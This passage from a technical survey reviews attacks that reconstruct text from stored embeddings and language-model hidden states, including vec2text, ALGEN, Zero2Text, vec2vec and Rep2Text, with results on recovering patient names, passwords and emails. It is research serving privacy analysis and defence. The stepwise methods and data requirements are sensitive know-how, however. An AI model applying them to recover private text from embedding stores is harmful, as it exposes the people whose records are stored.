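| 20 corrections | 40.2% (83.9) | 15.0% (61.9) | 3.2% (43.1) |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% (85.4) | 14.8% (62.3) | 3.4% (44.4) |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0% (97.3) | 60.9% (83.4) | 8.0% (55.0) |

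Most of the greedy method's gains come in the first 20 rounds. Beam search then more than doubles the exact-match rate in every column. It changes BLEU less, because many of the greedy results were already within a word or two of the original. For the longer passages, the token F1 was 84 even though only 8% were recovered exactly.

In a separate test, Morris and colleagues applied an inverter to BEIR, a benchmark of document collections from different fields. The inverter had not seen any of these collections in training except MS MARCO. The table shows BLEU for some of them, along with the scores Seputis and Langerak obtained when they repeated the test in 2025.

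| Collection | Average tokens | Base model | Vec2text | Vec2text, Seputis and Langerak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 15.7 | 36.2 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal-1M (tweets) | 23.7 | 13.2 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72.1 | 15.5 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 12.8 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 94.7 | 11.0 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 127.4 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
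| TREC-News (news articles) | 128.0 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Scores fall as texts get longer, but the collections also differ in subject and style, so length doesn't explain all of the decline. In the original results, the method scored 59.6 BLEU on MS MARCO, the source of its training data, and 44.9 on Climate-FEVER, whose texts are almost the same length. Unfamiliar material therefore probably lowered BLEU by around 15 points in this case. That estimate is uncertain, because the reproduction found a gap of only about 3 points between the same two collections. The original attack recovered 66% of Quora's short questions exactly, although it was trained on web passages.

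Morris and colleagues also tested vec2text on clinical notes, the most sensitive material in their study. The notes came from a version of MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, in which other researchers had replaced the names removed for privacy with invented ones. Morris and colleagues cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only notes with at least one name, and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names. The base model alone recovered 11% of full names. The notes are full of abbreviations and unusual punctuation, so an attack can easily miss one symbol while getting the patient's name right. Sometimes the name came out slightly wrong, as when "Arntson" became "Arpson". Recovery was best for general words such as "arrived" and "transferred" and worst for detailed medical terms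 such as "hypoxic".

### Repeating the experiments

Seputis and Langerak ran the published inverters instead of training their own. They therefore checked the reported scores, but not whether another team could train an equally good inverter from the published description.

A reproduction of vec2text confirmed its main result. On 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, with beam search, the exact-match rate was 94.0%, compared with 92.0% in the original paper. For ada-002 and passages of about 81 tokens, it was 8.1%, compared with 8.0%. Without beam search, the GTR-base inverter reached 59.1% after 50 corrections, compared with 40.6% in the original table. Morris and colleagues also report 52.0% for greedy correction elsewhere in the original paper, so the greedy figure seems to depend on details of the setup that neither paper specifies.

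The 60.9% recovery rate for ada-002 at 32 tokens remains unconfirmed because the inverter behind it was never public. Seputis and Langerak used the 128-token inverter instead and recovered only 4.8% of the texts. Its BLEU was 40.8 after one greedy correction and 37.9 after 50. They concluded that inverters work best on texts of the length they were trained on, but could not clearly explain why this one did so badly at 32 tokens.

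Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same inverter scored 95.1 on Quora questions that average only 16 tokens. The way the test texts were shortened may also matter. Quora questions are complete, whereas a web passage cut at 32 tokens usually stops mid-sentence. The inverter had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, most of them probably whole. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it matters in practice because database owners usually store embeddings of complete passages or of chunks cut at a fixed length, and an inverter that works well on one may not work well on the other.

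The reproduced BEIR scores are close to the originals for some collections and far below them for others. Seputis and Langerak tested each collection on 200 texts. They found logs indicating that the original team may have used versions of the inverter with more training, and had tested some collections on as few as 90 texts.

Seputis and Langerak sampled 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three levels of strength. The ada-002 inverter recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, without any training on passwords. Its token F1 on the three groups was 36, 22 and 6, almost identical to its exact match, so it usually recovered either the whole password or none of it. The GTR-base inverter recovered no passwords, even though it had a similar token F1. Seputis and Langerak suggest that its smaller training set may be responsible. Length may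 matter too, since the inverter was trained on 32-token passages and the easy passwords average 3.5 tokens.

Increasing the number of corrections (up to 128) or the beam width (up to 32) improved vec2text's BLEU score. For a fixed amount of computing time, extra corrections usually helped more than a wider beam.

### Newer commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes tested whether vec2text works on two newer encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained a new inverter for each, and one for GTR-base as a reference, on about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages of up to 128 tokens. They changed the method only to accommodate different vector lengths and the companies' interfaces.

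The tests used five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each. Every sample was 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly 15 to 20 tokens of English prose. The general instructions are requests that people might type to a chat assistant. The health-related instructions come from the same source, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital". For the paraphrased set, a language model reworded each general instruction while keeping its meaning.

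| Exact match | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The matching rule ignores capitalisation and strips whitespace, so a strict comparison could only lower these figures. The effect is probably small for ordinary questions but could matter more for code, where changing capital letters can change what a program does.

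The attack still recovers some texts exactly from commercial encoders newer than the one in the original study. The results are weaker evidence about which encoder is safest. With 800 samples, the sampling margin around the 47.4% is about 3.5 percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain OpenAI's lead on health questions. But Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter only once, and another run could give different results. The encoders differ in training data and design as well as vector length, so the higher scores for the 1,536-number vectors don't show that longer vectors leak more. GTR-base, which has the shortest vectors, had a higher BLEU than mistral-embed on paraphrased instructions (24.4 against 13.8).

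The study also does not show that medical text is easier to invert. The health questions are unlike hospital notes, and the inverter's prior probably accounts for part of their score. The lower scores for paraphrases are also ambiguous. Rewording may make a text harder to identify from its embedding, or the new wording may be less common, so the inverter's prior helps less.

Elaasar and Lopes also give sample reconstructions. Some fall outside their own length range, so the samples show the kinds of error that occur but don't represent the test set. In one, a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment, so an eavesdropper would learn the topic but not the exact question.

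Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of texts from GTR-base embeddings, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered between 6% and 15% from the same encoder, on texts that were mostly shorter. But Elaasar and Lopes used a much weaker attack, with at most five greedy corrections instead of 50 with beam search. Their inverters made two passes through the training data, where Morris and colleagues reported 100, and the training passages were longer than the test texts and came from a different source. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could recover, and Elaasar and Lopes say that more training or search might change them.

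### What the attack depends on

Most of vec2text's accuracy comes from repeatedly querying the encoder and using the mismatch between the hypothesis's embedding and the target embedding to decide how to rewrite the text. Morris and colleagues trained a version of the corrector that never received the embedding of its current hypothesis. After 50 greedy rounds, it had recovered 4.2% of the Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the full version. Querying the encoder also helps little without the corrector. When the researchers took several guesses from the base model and used the encoder only to pick the closest, at most 1% matched exactly. Adding random noise to the stored vectors, one of the proposed defences, interferes with the comparison between embeddings.

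The quality of the first guess hardly matters once the corrector is trained. After 20 rounds, the corrector recovered 50.0% of passages when it started from 32 random tokens, 49.8% when it started from the word "the" repeated 32 times, and 51.6% when it started from the base model's guess. Training still requires the base model, because the corrector learns by fixing the base model's guesses.

The attack also works better on short texts, although the vector has enough capacity for longer ones. Specifying 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 1,900 bits, while an ada-002 embedding has 1,536 numbers, or about 49,000 bits at 32 bits each. But training for search doesn't particularly reward an encoder for preserving exact wording.

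When the attack fails, we can often tell whether the embedding or the search caused the failure. The original text always has a cosine similarity of 1 with its own embedding. If the search ends on a text with a lower similarity, the embedding did distinguish the two texts and the search failed to find the original. Rounding in the stored vectors can hide very small differences. The embedding is the cause when a different text has the same embedding, which is called a collision. Li and colleagues argued that collisions are inherent because encoders commonly average the vectors of individual tokens, which discards information. But among 1,000 reconstructions that Morris and colleagues examined, very few had both a high cosine similarity and a low BLEU score.

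This suggests that a better search would recover more of the longer texts, and that 8% at 81 tokens is a lower bound. It's less clear how many more it would recover. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, while popular encoders accept thousands. As texts get longer, the embeddings of near-identical versions may become too similar to guide a corrector, even if they are never the same.

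Finally, an attacker needs many training texts that are similar to the stored ones in length and kind and embedded by the same encoder. The 128-token inverter did far worse on shortened passages, and scores fell outside MS MARCO, which both suggest that the texts need to be similar. Quora and the passwords are partial exceptions, since an inverter trained on web passages recovered these quite different texts. The encoder requirement is stricter, because each inverter learns the errors of one encoder and has to query it at every correction. Morris and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reduce those queries by training an imitation of the encoder and querying that instead, but they did not test this.

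## Inverting embeddings with few or no matched texts

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings because its inverter learns one encoder's vectors from scratch. An attacker who steals a database may have only a few pairs and may be unable to query the victim encoder (the one that produced the stored vectors). Later attacks need fewer pairs from the victim encoder because they split the problem into two tasks. One is learning to generate text from vectors, which takes a lot of data but can be done with any encoder and public text. The other is learning how the victim encoder's vectors relate to that encoder's, which takes much less data.

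### Thousands of leaked pairs and no queries

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has 8,000 leaked documents with their embeddings and can't query the encoder. The attacker uses these pairs to build a surrogate, a published encoder followed by a small linear layer. Training pulls the surrogate's embedding of each leaked document towards the real one and preserves the cosine similarities between documents. The attacker then embeds a large outside collection with the surrogate and trains a decoder to turn those embeddings back into text.

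The surrogate is imperfect, so a decoder trained on its embeddings may fail on real ones. To reduce the mismatch, a second network learns to tell surrogate embeddings from real ones, while the surrogate learns to make them indistinguishable.

Huang and colleagues compared this with Li and colleagues' attack, trained on the 8,000 pairs alone. Against OpenAI's ada-002, the surrogate raised ROUGE-L from 14 to 22 on question-answer pairs from Wikipedia, from 11 to 20 on film reviews, and from 6 to 13 on news. Despite these large relative gains, text that scores 22 is still far from the original wording. With only 500 pairs, against a different encoder, the full method scored 14 on the Wikipedia data.

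The same attack did much better at recovering facts about people. Huang and colleagues report that, on hospital notes, it identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. High accuracy means less for a rare disease, because always answering "no" would usually be correct.

### Mapping stored vectors into the attacker's space

In *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025), the attacker maps the victim encoder's vectors into the space of a local encoder, rather than imitating the victim encoder. The attacker trains one decoder on 150,000 public texts and their local embeddings, and reuses it for every victim.

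Suppose the attacker has $b$ leaked pairs. Stack the victim embeddings as the rows of a matrix $V$, and the local embeddings of the same texts as the rows of $A$. The attacker looks for a matrix $W$ that makes $VW$ as close as possible to $A$:

$$W = \arg\min_W \|VW - A\|^2 = (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top A.$$

The attacker multiplies a stolen embedding $e$, written as a row vector, by $W$, and the decoder generates text from the result, $eW$. Fitting $W$ takes one calculation and no training.

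With 1,000 pairs, the attack reached a ROUGE-L of 41.5 on ada-002 and 41.3 on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. With the same number of pairs, vec2text scored below 20 on the encoders that Chen and colleagues tried. The decoder limits the result more than the map does. Given the local encoder's own embeddings, with no translation, the decoder scored 54.2, which Chen and colleagues treat as the upper bound. A better decoder would raise that bound. The attacker can query the local encoder freely, so a corrector like vec2text's might also help until errors in $W$ became the main obstacle.

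Chen and colleagues also report a ROUGE-L of 10 from a single leaked pair and call this a partially successful inversion. That's doubtful. The inverse in the formula exists only when there are at least as many pairs as the victim embedding has numbers. With fewer, the usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest $W$ that fits. For one pair $(v, a)$ it gives

$$eW = \frac{e \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, a.$$

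With one pair, the decoder receives the same vector $a$ for every text, multiplied by a single number, so it can learn almost nothing about the target. Random vectors scored 7.1 on the same test, three points lower, and that gap may only mean that a real embedding leads the decoder to write more ordinary prose than random noise does. With $b$ pairs, $eW$ is a weighted mixture of $b$ local embeddings, which carries more information as $b$ grows. The score passed 20 at about 30 pairs.

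The figures above 41 also depend on testing with text like the decoder's training data, which in Chen and colleagues' case was general web text. On search passages from MS MARCO, ROUGE-L against ada-002 fell to 19. About 28% of the words in the reconstructions were right, but under 5% of the adjacent word pairs were. An English decoder applied to a French embedding kept most of the meaning, though it could not reproduce the French wording. It gave "a chemical compound composed of carbon" for a phrase that means "an organic compound that contains only carbon".

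### Queries but no pairs

An attacker who can query the victim encoder does not need leaked texts. ZSinvert, a 2025 method, uses these queries to guide an ordinary language model in three stages.

1. The language model starts writing from an open-ended prompt, and a beam search keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target.
2. The language model paraphrases the resulting draft, and the same search steers the paraphrase towards the target.
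3. A correction model rewrites the text. The attacker trains it in advance, and it isn't tied to any particular encoder.

ZSinvert's first stage produces only a rough draft because it compares the opening words of a text with an embedding of the whole text, so a good opening may score worse than a phrase that mentions the topic. ZSinvert's results therefore concern semantic leakage, meaning whether the output reveals the original's topic or some fact in it. They aren't evidence that an attacker can recover the original sentence.

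Embedding every candidate takes many queries. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduced the number by estimating most of the embeddings. Their method also builds the text one token at a time with a language model, but embeds each candidate with a free local encoder first. It sends only the most promising candidates to the victim encoder and uses the answers to fit a map from local to victim space:

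$$W = (L^\top L + \lambda I)^{-1} L^\top T.$$

The rows of $L$ are the local embeddings of the candidates queried so far, and the rows of $T$ are their true embeddings. ALGEN uses the same kind of fit in the opposite direction. The term $\lambda I$ ensures that the inverse exists however few pairs there are. The method refits $W$ after each round. Because every pair comes from a guess at one text, $W$ only has to be accurate for texts like that one.

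Each candidate's score combines the language model's own preference for the token with the estimated similarity to the target:

$$S = Z(\text{logit}) + \kappa\, Z(\cos(\hat{e}, e)).$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the candidate's estimated embedding and $Z$ puts the two quantities on a common scale. The weight $\kappa$ is the average similarity between estimated and true embeddings in the latest queries, so the search relies more on the map as the map improves.

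Kim and colleagues tested 200 passages from MS MARCO and 200 from PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature. They gave each competing attack 1,000 pairs from unrelated web text.

| ROUGE-L on text-embedding-3-small | MS MARCO | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' transfer attack | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Vec2text with corrector | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| ALGEN | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Zero2Text | 25.6 | 25.6 |

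Zero2Text's score doesn't drop on medical text because the method isn't trained on text from any domain. But the comparison favours it, since the other attacks use the same 1,000 pairs for all the texts, while Zero2Text makes new queries for each one. An attacker with unrestricted queries could also create millions of pairs and train vec2text on them. Elaasar and Lopes did this for the same encoder and recovered some texts word for word.

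Zero2Text's reconstructions also had an average cosine similarity of only 0.70 with the target embeddings, so they were still far from the original texts.

### Finding out which encoder to query

These query attacks fail if the attacker doesn't know where to send the queries. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, showed how to identify the encoder behind a search service that returns documents but no vectors, scores or ranking. If the document collection is public, the attacker can build the same search with each candidate encoder. For a given query, let $S_v$ be the set of documents that the service returns and $S_c$ the set that candidate $c$ returns. Their overlap is

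$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}.$$

The attacker rules out a candidate if any query gives $J$ below 1, and continues until one remains. Ordinary questions often retrieve the same documents under several encoders, so Raelijohn and colleagues also tried odd queries, such as random strings and the instruction "Short answer only". Some queries distinguished the encoders even when a second model re-sorted the results before the service returned them.

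The method can only choose from a list of encoders, so it gives the wrong answer or none if the true encoder isn't on it. It also doesn't obtain any stored vectors. But if anyone can download the encoder or pay to use it, knowing its name is enough to start making pairs of texts and embeddings.

### Neither pairs nor queries

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, considered an attacker who has vectors from an unknown encoder but not the texts behind them, and who cannot query the encoder. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate those vectors into the embedding space of an encoder the attacker has. It relies on the conjecture that encoders trained for the same purpose arrange texts in much the same pattern, so their spaces differ mainly in their coordinates.

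Let $F_1$ translate from the unknown space to the known one and $F_2$ translate back. Both pass through a shared intermediate space, and training combines several losses:

- **Adversarial losses** reward translated vectors that a second network can't distinguish from real vectors in the known space, and apply the same test in the intermediate space. By themselves they'd accept a translator that turned an email about trades into the vector of a plausible text about football.
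- **A reconstruction loss** requires that a vector sent into the intermediate space and back to its own space comes out unchanged.
- **A cycle-consistency loss** requires that a vector translated there and back returns to its starting point: $\mathbb{E}\|F_2(F_1(u)) - u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|F_1(F_2(v)) - v\|^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors from the unknown and known spaces. A translator that scrambled the texts could still pass if $F_2$ undid the scrambling.
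- **A vector-space-preservation loss** keeps the dot products between pairs of vectors consistent across the two spaces. This makes scrambling costly, because moving a text to the wrong place changes its similarity to the others.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings from each encoder, computed from different passages of the Natural Questions dataset. They measured how often a translated vector was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For pairs of encoders built on different pretrained networks, the rate was 82% to 100%. Removing either the cycle-consistency or the preservation loss for one such pair reduced it to zero. On hospital notes, which are unlike the training texts, the rate was between 1% and 60%.

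A good translation lets the attacker use any tool made for the known encoder. Jha and colleagues applied ZSinvert to translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and of 50 tweets. GPT-4o judged that the outputs revealed information in the original for up to 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets, depending on the pair of encoders.

The judge's criterion is lenient, since one correct detail can be enough. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as a garbled line about emails discussing an employee's complaint to the public. A message to John about trades became a remark that future transactions may await "John G". An eavesdropper would learn the subject and perhaps a name. The percentages are the best among many encoder pairs, and with 50 emails, a rate near 80% has a sampling margin of about 11 points.

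Jha and colleagues also tried to infer attributes without generating text. They embedded the names of possible topics or diseases with the known encoder and looked for the names closest to each translated vector. For tweets, the right topic came first 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as with the known encoder's own embeddings. For hospital notes, they counted a success if any of the ten closest disease names was correct. The success rate was 9% to 36% between encoders built on different networks, compared with 76% to 100% when one encoder embedded both the notes and the names.

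This attack needs no matched pairs or queries, but it is still hard to carry out in practice. The translators for emails and hospital notes were trained on a million Natural Questions embeddings from the victim encoder. A thief who stole only the embeddings of a company's emails would have to train on those, alongside similar texts embedded with the known encoder. The thief would also need enough stolen embeddings. In one test, 50,000 worked nearly as well as a million, but 10,000 gave a correct match only 1% of the time.

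Training is also unreliable. For one pair of encoders built on different networks, only 3 of 15 runs succeeded within a fixed training time. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. An attacker without matched pairs can't measure accuracy, so they would have to recognise a good run some other way.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, addressed the cost and instability by dropping the adversarial training. His method groups the vectors in each space into clusters, on the assumption that the same themes recur in both collections. It then matches clusters by their similarities to one another. If $S^A_{ij}$ is the similarity between clusters $i$ and $j$ in one space and $S^B$ holds the similarities in the other, it searches for the matching $\pi$ that maximises

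$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

A vector's similarities to the matched clusters give its approximate position in a form that can be compared across the two spaces. The method pairs each vector with the average of the vectors in the other space whose similarities are closest to its own, fits a rotation to these approximate pairs, and repeatedly refines the pairing and the fit.

Dar reports that mini-vec2vec matches or exceeds vec2vec's alignment using 60,000 samples instead of two million, on an ordinary processor. If a linear map is enough, that also helps explain why ALGEN needs so few pairs. Like vec2vec, though, mini-vec2vec assumes both sets of texts come from the same kind of source. It also only translates vectors, so recovering text still requires an inverter.

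The scores in the table come from different texts and encoders, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attack | Matched pairs | Queries to the victim encoder | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, as trained by Elaasar and Lopes | 8.8 million | Yes | Wording: 47.4% exact match on short health questions |
| Huang and colleagues' transfer attack | 8,000 | None | Some wording: ROUGE-L 10 to 22. Attributes: 80% to 99% accuracy on hospital notes |
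| ALGEN | 1,000 | None, if the pairs leaked | Some wording: ROUGE-L 41 on familiar text and 19 on unfamiliar text (ada-002) |
| ZSinvert | None | Yes, for every text | Topic and some facts |
| Zero2Text | None | Yes, for every text | Some wording: ROUGE-L 26 (text-embedding-3-small) |
| vec2vec with ZSinvert | None, but up to a million unmatched vectors | None | Some information from up to 80% of emails and 67% of tweets |
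| mini-vec2vec | None, but tens of thousands of unmatched vectors | None | Translated vectors only |

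## Inverters trained on a language model's hidden states

Researchers who study a language model usually have its weights, so they can run any text through it and collect as many pairs of text and hidden states as their computing resources allow. The attackers in the previous section could not do this. An inverter trained on these pairs can try to reconstruct the whole text from a single hidden state. The exact method of Nikolaou and colleagues needs no training, but it requires the hidden states at every position.

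Some text can be recovered with very little effort. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (2024) passed hidden states from each layer straight to the model's output head, which normally turns top-layer states into token scores, and took the highest-scoring token at each position. This recovered part of the input from any layer, probably because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the token's starting vector remains part of the sum. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, instead searched for token vectors that produce similar hidden states, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for images. That search also needs the states at all positions. None of the four defences they tried fully prevented it.

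### Building the inverter

To train an inverter, researchers run a large set of texts through the target model and save the activations at one layer. They then feed each activation $h$ to a second language model, the decoder, as one or more pseudo-tokens (often called soft tokens). They train the decoder to reproduce the original text, using the same loss that Li, Xu and Song used for their GPT-2 decoder, with the activation in place of the sentence embedding.

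Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained such inverters on 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. They wanted to know whether verbalizers could succeed by rebuilding the input, and concluded that on common benchmarks they could. Their main target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, and they inverted its activations at layer 15. They built three inverters:

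- For the activations of all positions, a second copy of Llama received them at its first layer, one vector per token. Both copies use vectors of the same length, so this needs no adapter.
- For the last position alone, another copy of Llama received the activation in place of one special token.
- Also for the last position alone, T5-base, the small model behind vec2text, received the activation through vec2text's projection.

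They trained the Llama inverters with LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. With $r = 16$, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

An adapter can do most of the work by itself. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, froze the decoder and trained only a small network that turns the last position's activation into $k$ pseudo-tokens:

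$$x_i = \text{LN}\big(W_s h + g_i \tilde{x}_i\big), \quad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

Here $W_s h$ is the activation itself, converted to the decoder's vector length if necessary, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the network's $i$-th output, $g_i$ is a learned weight, and LN rescales the result. Also training the decoder with LoRA raised ROUGE-L by only 4 points out of 100. The decoder can already generate text, so training mainly has to translate between the two models' vector spaces. The decoder need not match the target. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B inverted activations from Mistral-7B, another company's model, about equally well.

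### One position or all of them

Li and colleagues tested their inverters on short texts from a set of factual questions, which the inverters had not seen in training. They repeated the experiment with Ministral-8B as both target and inverter.

| Activations supplied | Inverter | BLEU, Llama target | BLEU, Ministral target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | Same model as the target | 95.5 | 95.9 |
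| Last position | T5-base | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Last position | Same model as the target | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The examples they give, here for the Llama target, show what these scores mean in practice.

| Original | From all positions | From the last position, T5-base |
|---|---|---|
| released in the United States on May 2, 2003. | Identical | Same wording, but dated September 23, 2003 |
| after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005. | Identical except for a capital letter | Same year, but with the Emirates Stadium as the new home |
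| is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow, | Identical with "this" added | Same relationship, but with Michael Swan and Joe Swan as the siblings |

The inverter recovered the kind of statement, its grammar, and sometimes a correct year from the last position's activation, but it got the names wrong. A reader would have no reason to doubt the stadium named in the second example.

Text is easier to recover from the hidden states at all positions than from the last one alone, partly because the inverter has more vectors to work with. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also points out that each state depends only on the text up to its position, so the inverter can recover the tokens in order. With only the last state, it has to recover every token from a single vector, which the model computed to predict the next token.

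T5-base did better than Llama on single activations, although it is much smaller and its training had not converged after two days. Li and colleagues suggest that its encoder-decoder architecture may suit the task. Another difference is that vec2text's projection normally spreads a vector over 16 pseudo-tokens, whereas the Llama inverter received it at one position. In the Rep2Text experiments, recovery from 16-token texts improved as the number of pseudo-tokens rose from 1 to 16, and fell again at 32. Some of T5-base's advantage may therefore come from how the activation enters the inverter.

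Rep2Text also shows how recovery from one activation changes with text length. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each length on Wikipedia text, using the same model as target and decoder. For the topic score, GPT-4.1-mini rated whether the original and recovered texts share a subject, and the rating was rescaled to 100.

| Tokens | Target and decoder | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Topic |
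|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 83 | 93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 78 | 91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 72 | 86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 68 | 82 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 22 | 63 | 72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 63 | 68 |

The change of model halfway down probably matters little, since the smaller model scored 45 on ROUGE-L at 16 tokens. As texts get longer, the wording becomes much harder to recover, but the topic can still be recovered fairly well.

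Zhao and colleagues trained a control inverter on activations paired with unrelated texts to measure how much the decoder contributes by itself. With this control, ROUGE-L on 16-token passages fell from 47 to 8 and BERTScore from 78 to 40. Most of the recovered wording must therefore come from the activation, but a decoder that has learned only the general style of Wikipedia can reach about half of the BERTScore. They also compare the BERTScore of 63 at 256 tokens with this control, which is a loose comparison because a control trained on 256-token texts might score differently.

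Vec2text's corrector, which accounted for most of its accuracy on embeddings, didn't help here. Zhao and colleagues trained a base model and a corrector on last-position activations from Mistral-7B, and 50 rounds of correction left BLEU at 15 on Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens. They suggest that these activations are less informative for editing than embeddings. The corrector may also have needed more training, since they gave it 10 passes through the data and Morris and colleagues had used 100.

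### The choice of layer

Li and colleagues chose layer 15 because earlier work on verbalizers had used it. They checked only one other layer, layer 7, because training an inverter took between 96 and 192 GPU-hours. Layer 7 reconstructions from all positions were about as useful for answering factual questions as those from layer 15, but reconstructions from the last position were somewhat less useful on most question sets.

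For single activations, the easiest layer to invert depends on the model. In the Rep2Text experiments with 16-token passages, ROUGE-L for Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 47 at layer 10 and fell to 37 at layer 30. For Mistral-7B it peaked at layer 15. Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, was easiest to invert near the top, scoring 61 at layer 26 and 43 at layer 4.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, found that recovery from Llama-3.1-8B generally improved with depth and was best at layer 31. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the later paper used texts of up to 64 tokens and measured whether a reconstruction could answer questions about the original, rather than how many words matched. The last position can collect information about earlier tokens only through attention, so after a few layers it may not yet have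 much of the content needed to answer the questions. Later layers turn the state towards predicting the next token, which may make the exact wording harder to read.

### Training the inverter to preserve what matters

The reconstruction loss treats every token alike, so getting "the" wrong adds as much loss as getting a surname wrong if the inverter gave both correct tokens the same probability. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduces AVPO, which adds a second stage of training that rewards reconstructions for preserving the meaning and specific facts of the input. AVPO is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent details that the activation does not support.

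AVPO's adapter projects a last-position activation into eight vectors, and 64 learned query vectors attend to these to produce 64 pseudo-tokens. A decoder with LoRA then writes a reconstruction of the text. The decoder always gets the same instruction and never sees a question about the text. A separate, frozen model answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so a researcher can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. Verbalizers such as activation oracles, by contrast, answer a question directly from the activation.

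After ordinary reconstruction training, the second stage works as follows:

1. The inverter writes eight candidate reconstructions $\hat{x}$ for each training activation.
2. Each candidate receives a reward, $R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$. For $G$ and $D$, a language model answers one question about the text's gist and one about a detail, using only the candidate, and a judge grades the answers against the original. $A$ is the F1 score over proper nouns and numbers.
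3. The highest-scoring candidate that isn't repetitive becomes the preferred text $z^+$ and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected text $z^-$, provided that their rewards differ by more than 0.2 and $z^+$ is at least as accurate on names and numbers.
4. The inverter trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right]\right).$$

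Here $\pi$ is the inverter, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta = 0.1$. The loss falls as the inverter raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. The stage can run again, starting from the improved inverter.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B activations on 1,560 held-out texts, including news, encyclopedia entries and chat requests. The inverter's decoder was Qwen3-4B, half the size of the target.

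| Method | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best verbalizer tested | 45 | 53 | – |
| Inverter, reconstruction training only | 35 | 43 | 1.5% |
| After one round of DPO | 44 | 50 | 11% |
| After four rounds | 63 | 62 | 37% |

In a control on a different model, the researchers fine-tuned the inverter on the preferred texts alone. Gist and detail scores rose by 1 point or less, compared with 7 to 8 points for DPO, so the contrast with rejected texts seems essential. The comparison with verbalizers is less fair, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. DPO therefore optimised the inverter for almost exactly the score in the table, while the verbalizers had no such training.

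A test on 250 one-sentence summaries of fictitious patients gives a more direct measure of hallucination. Here the inverter used Llama-3.1-8B as its decoder.

| Method | Invented a name | Correct name | Age within 2 years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three verbalizers | 87–99% | 1–9% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| Inverter, reconstruction training only | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| After four rounds of DPO | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
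| Guessing without any activation | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

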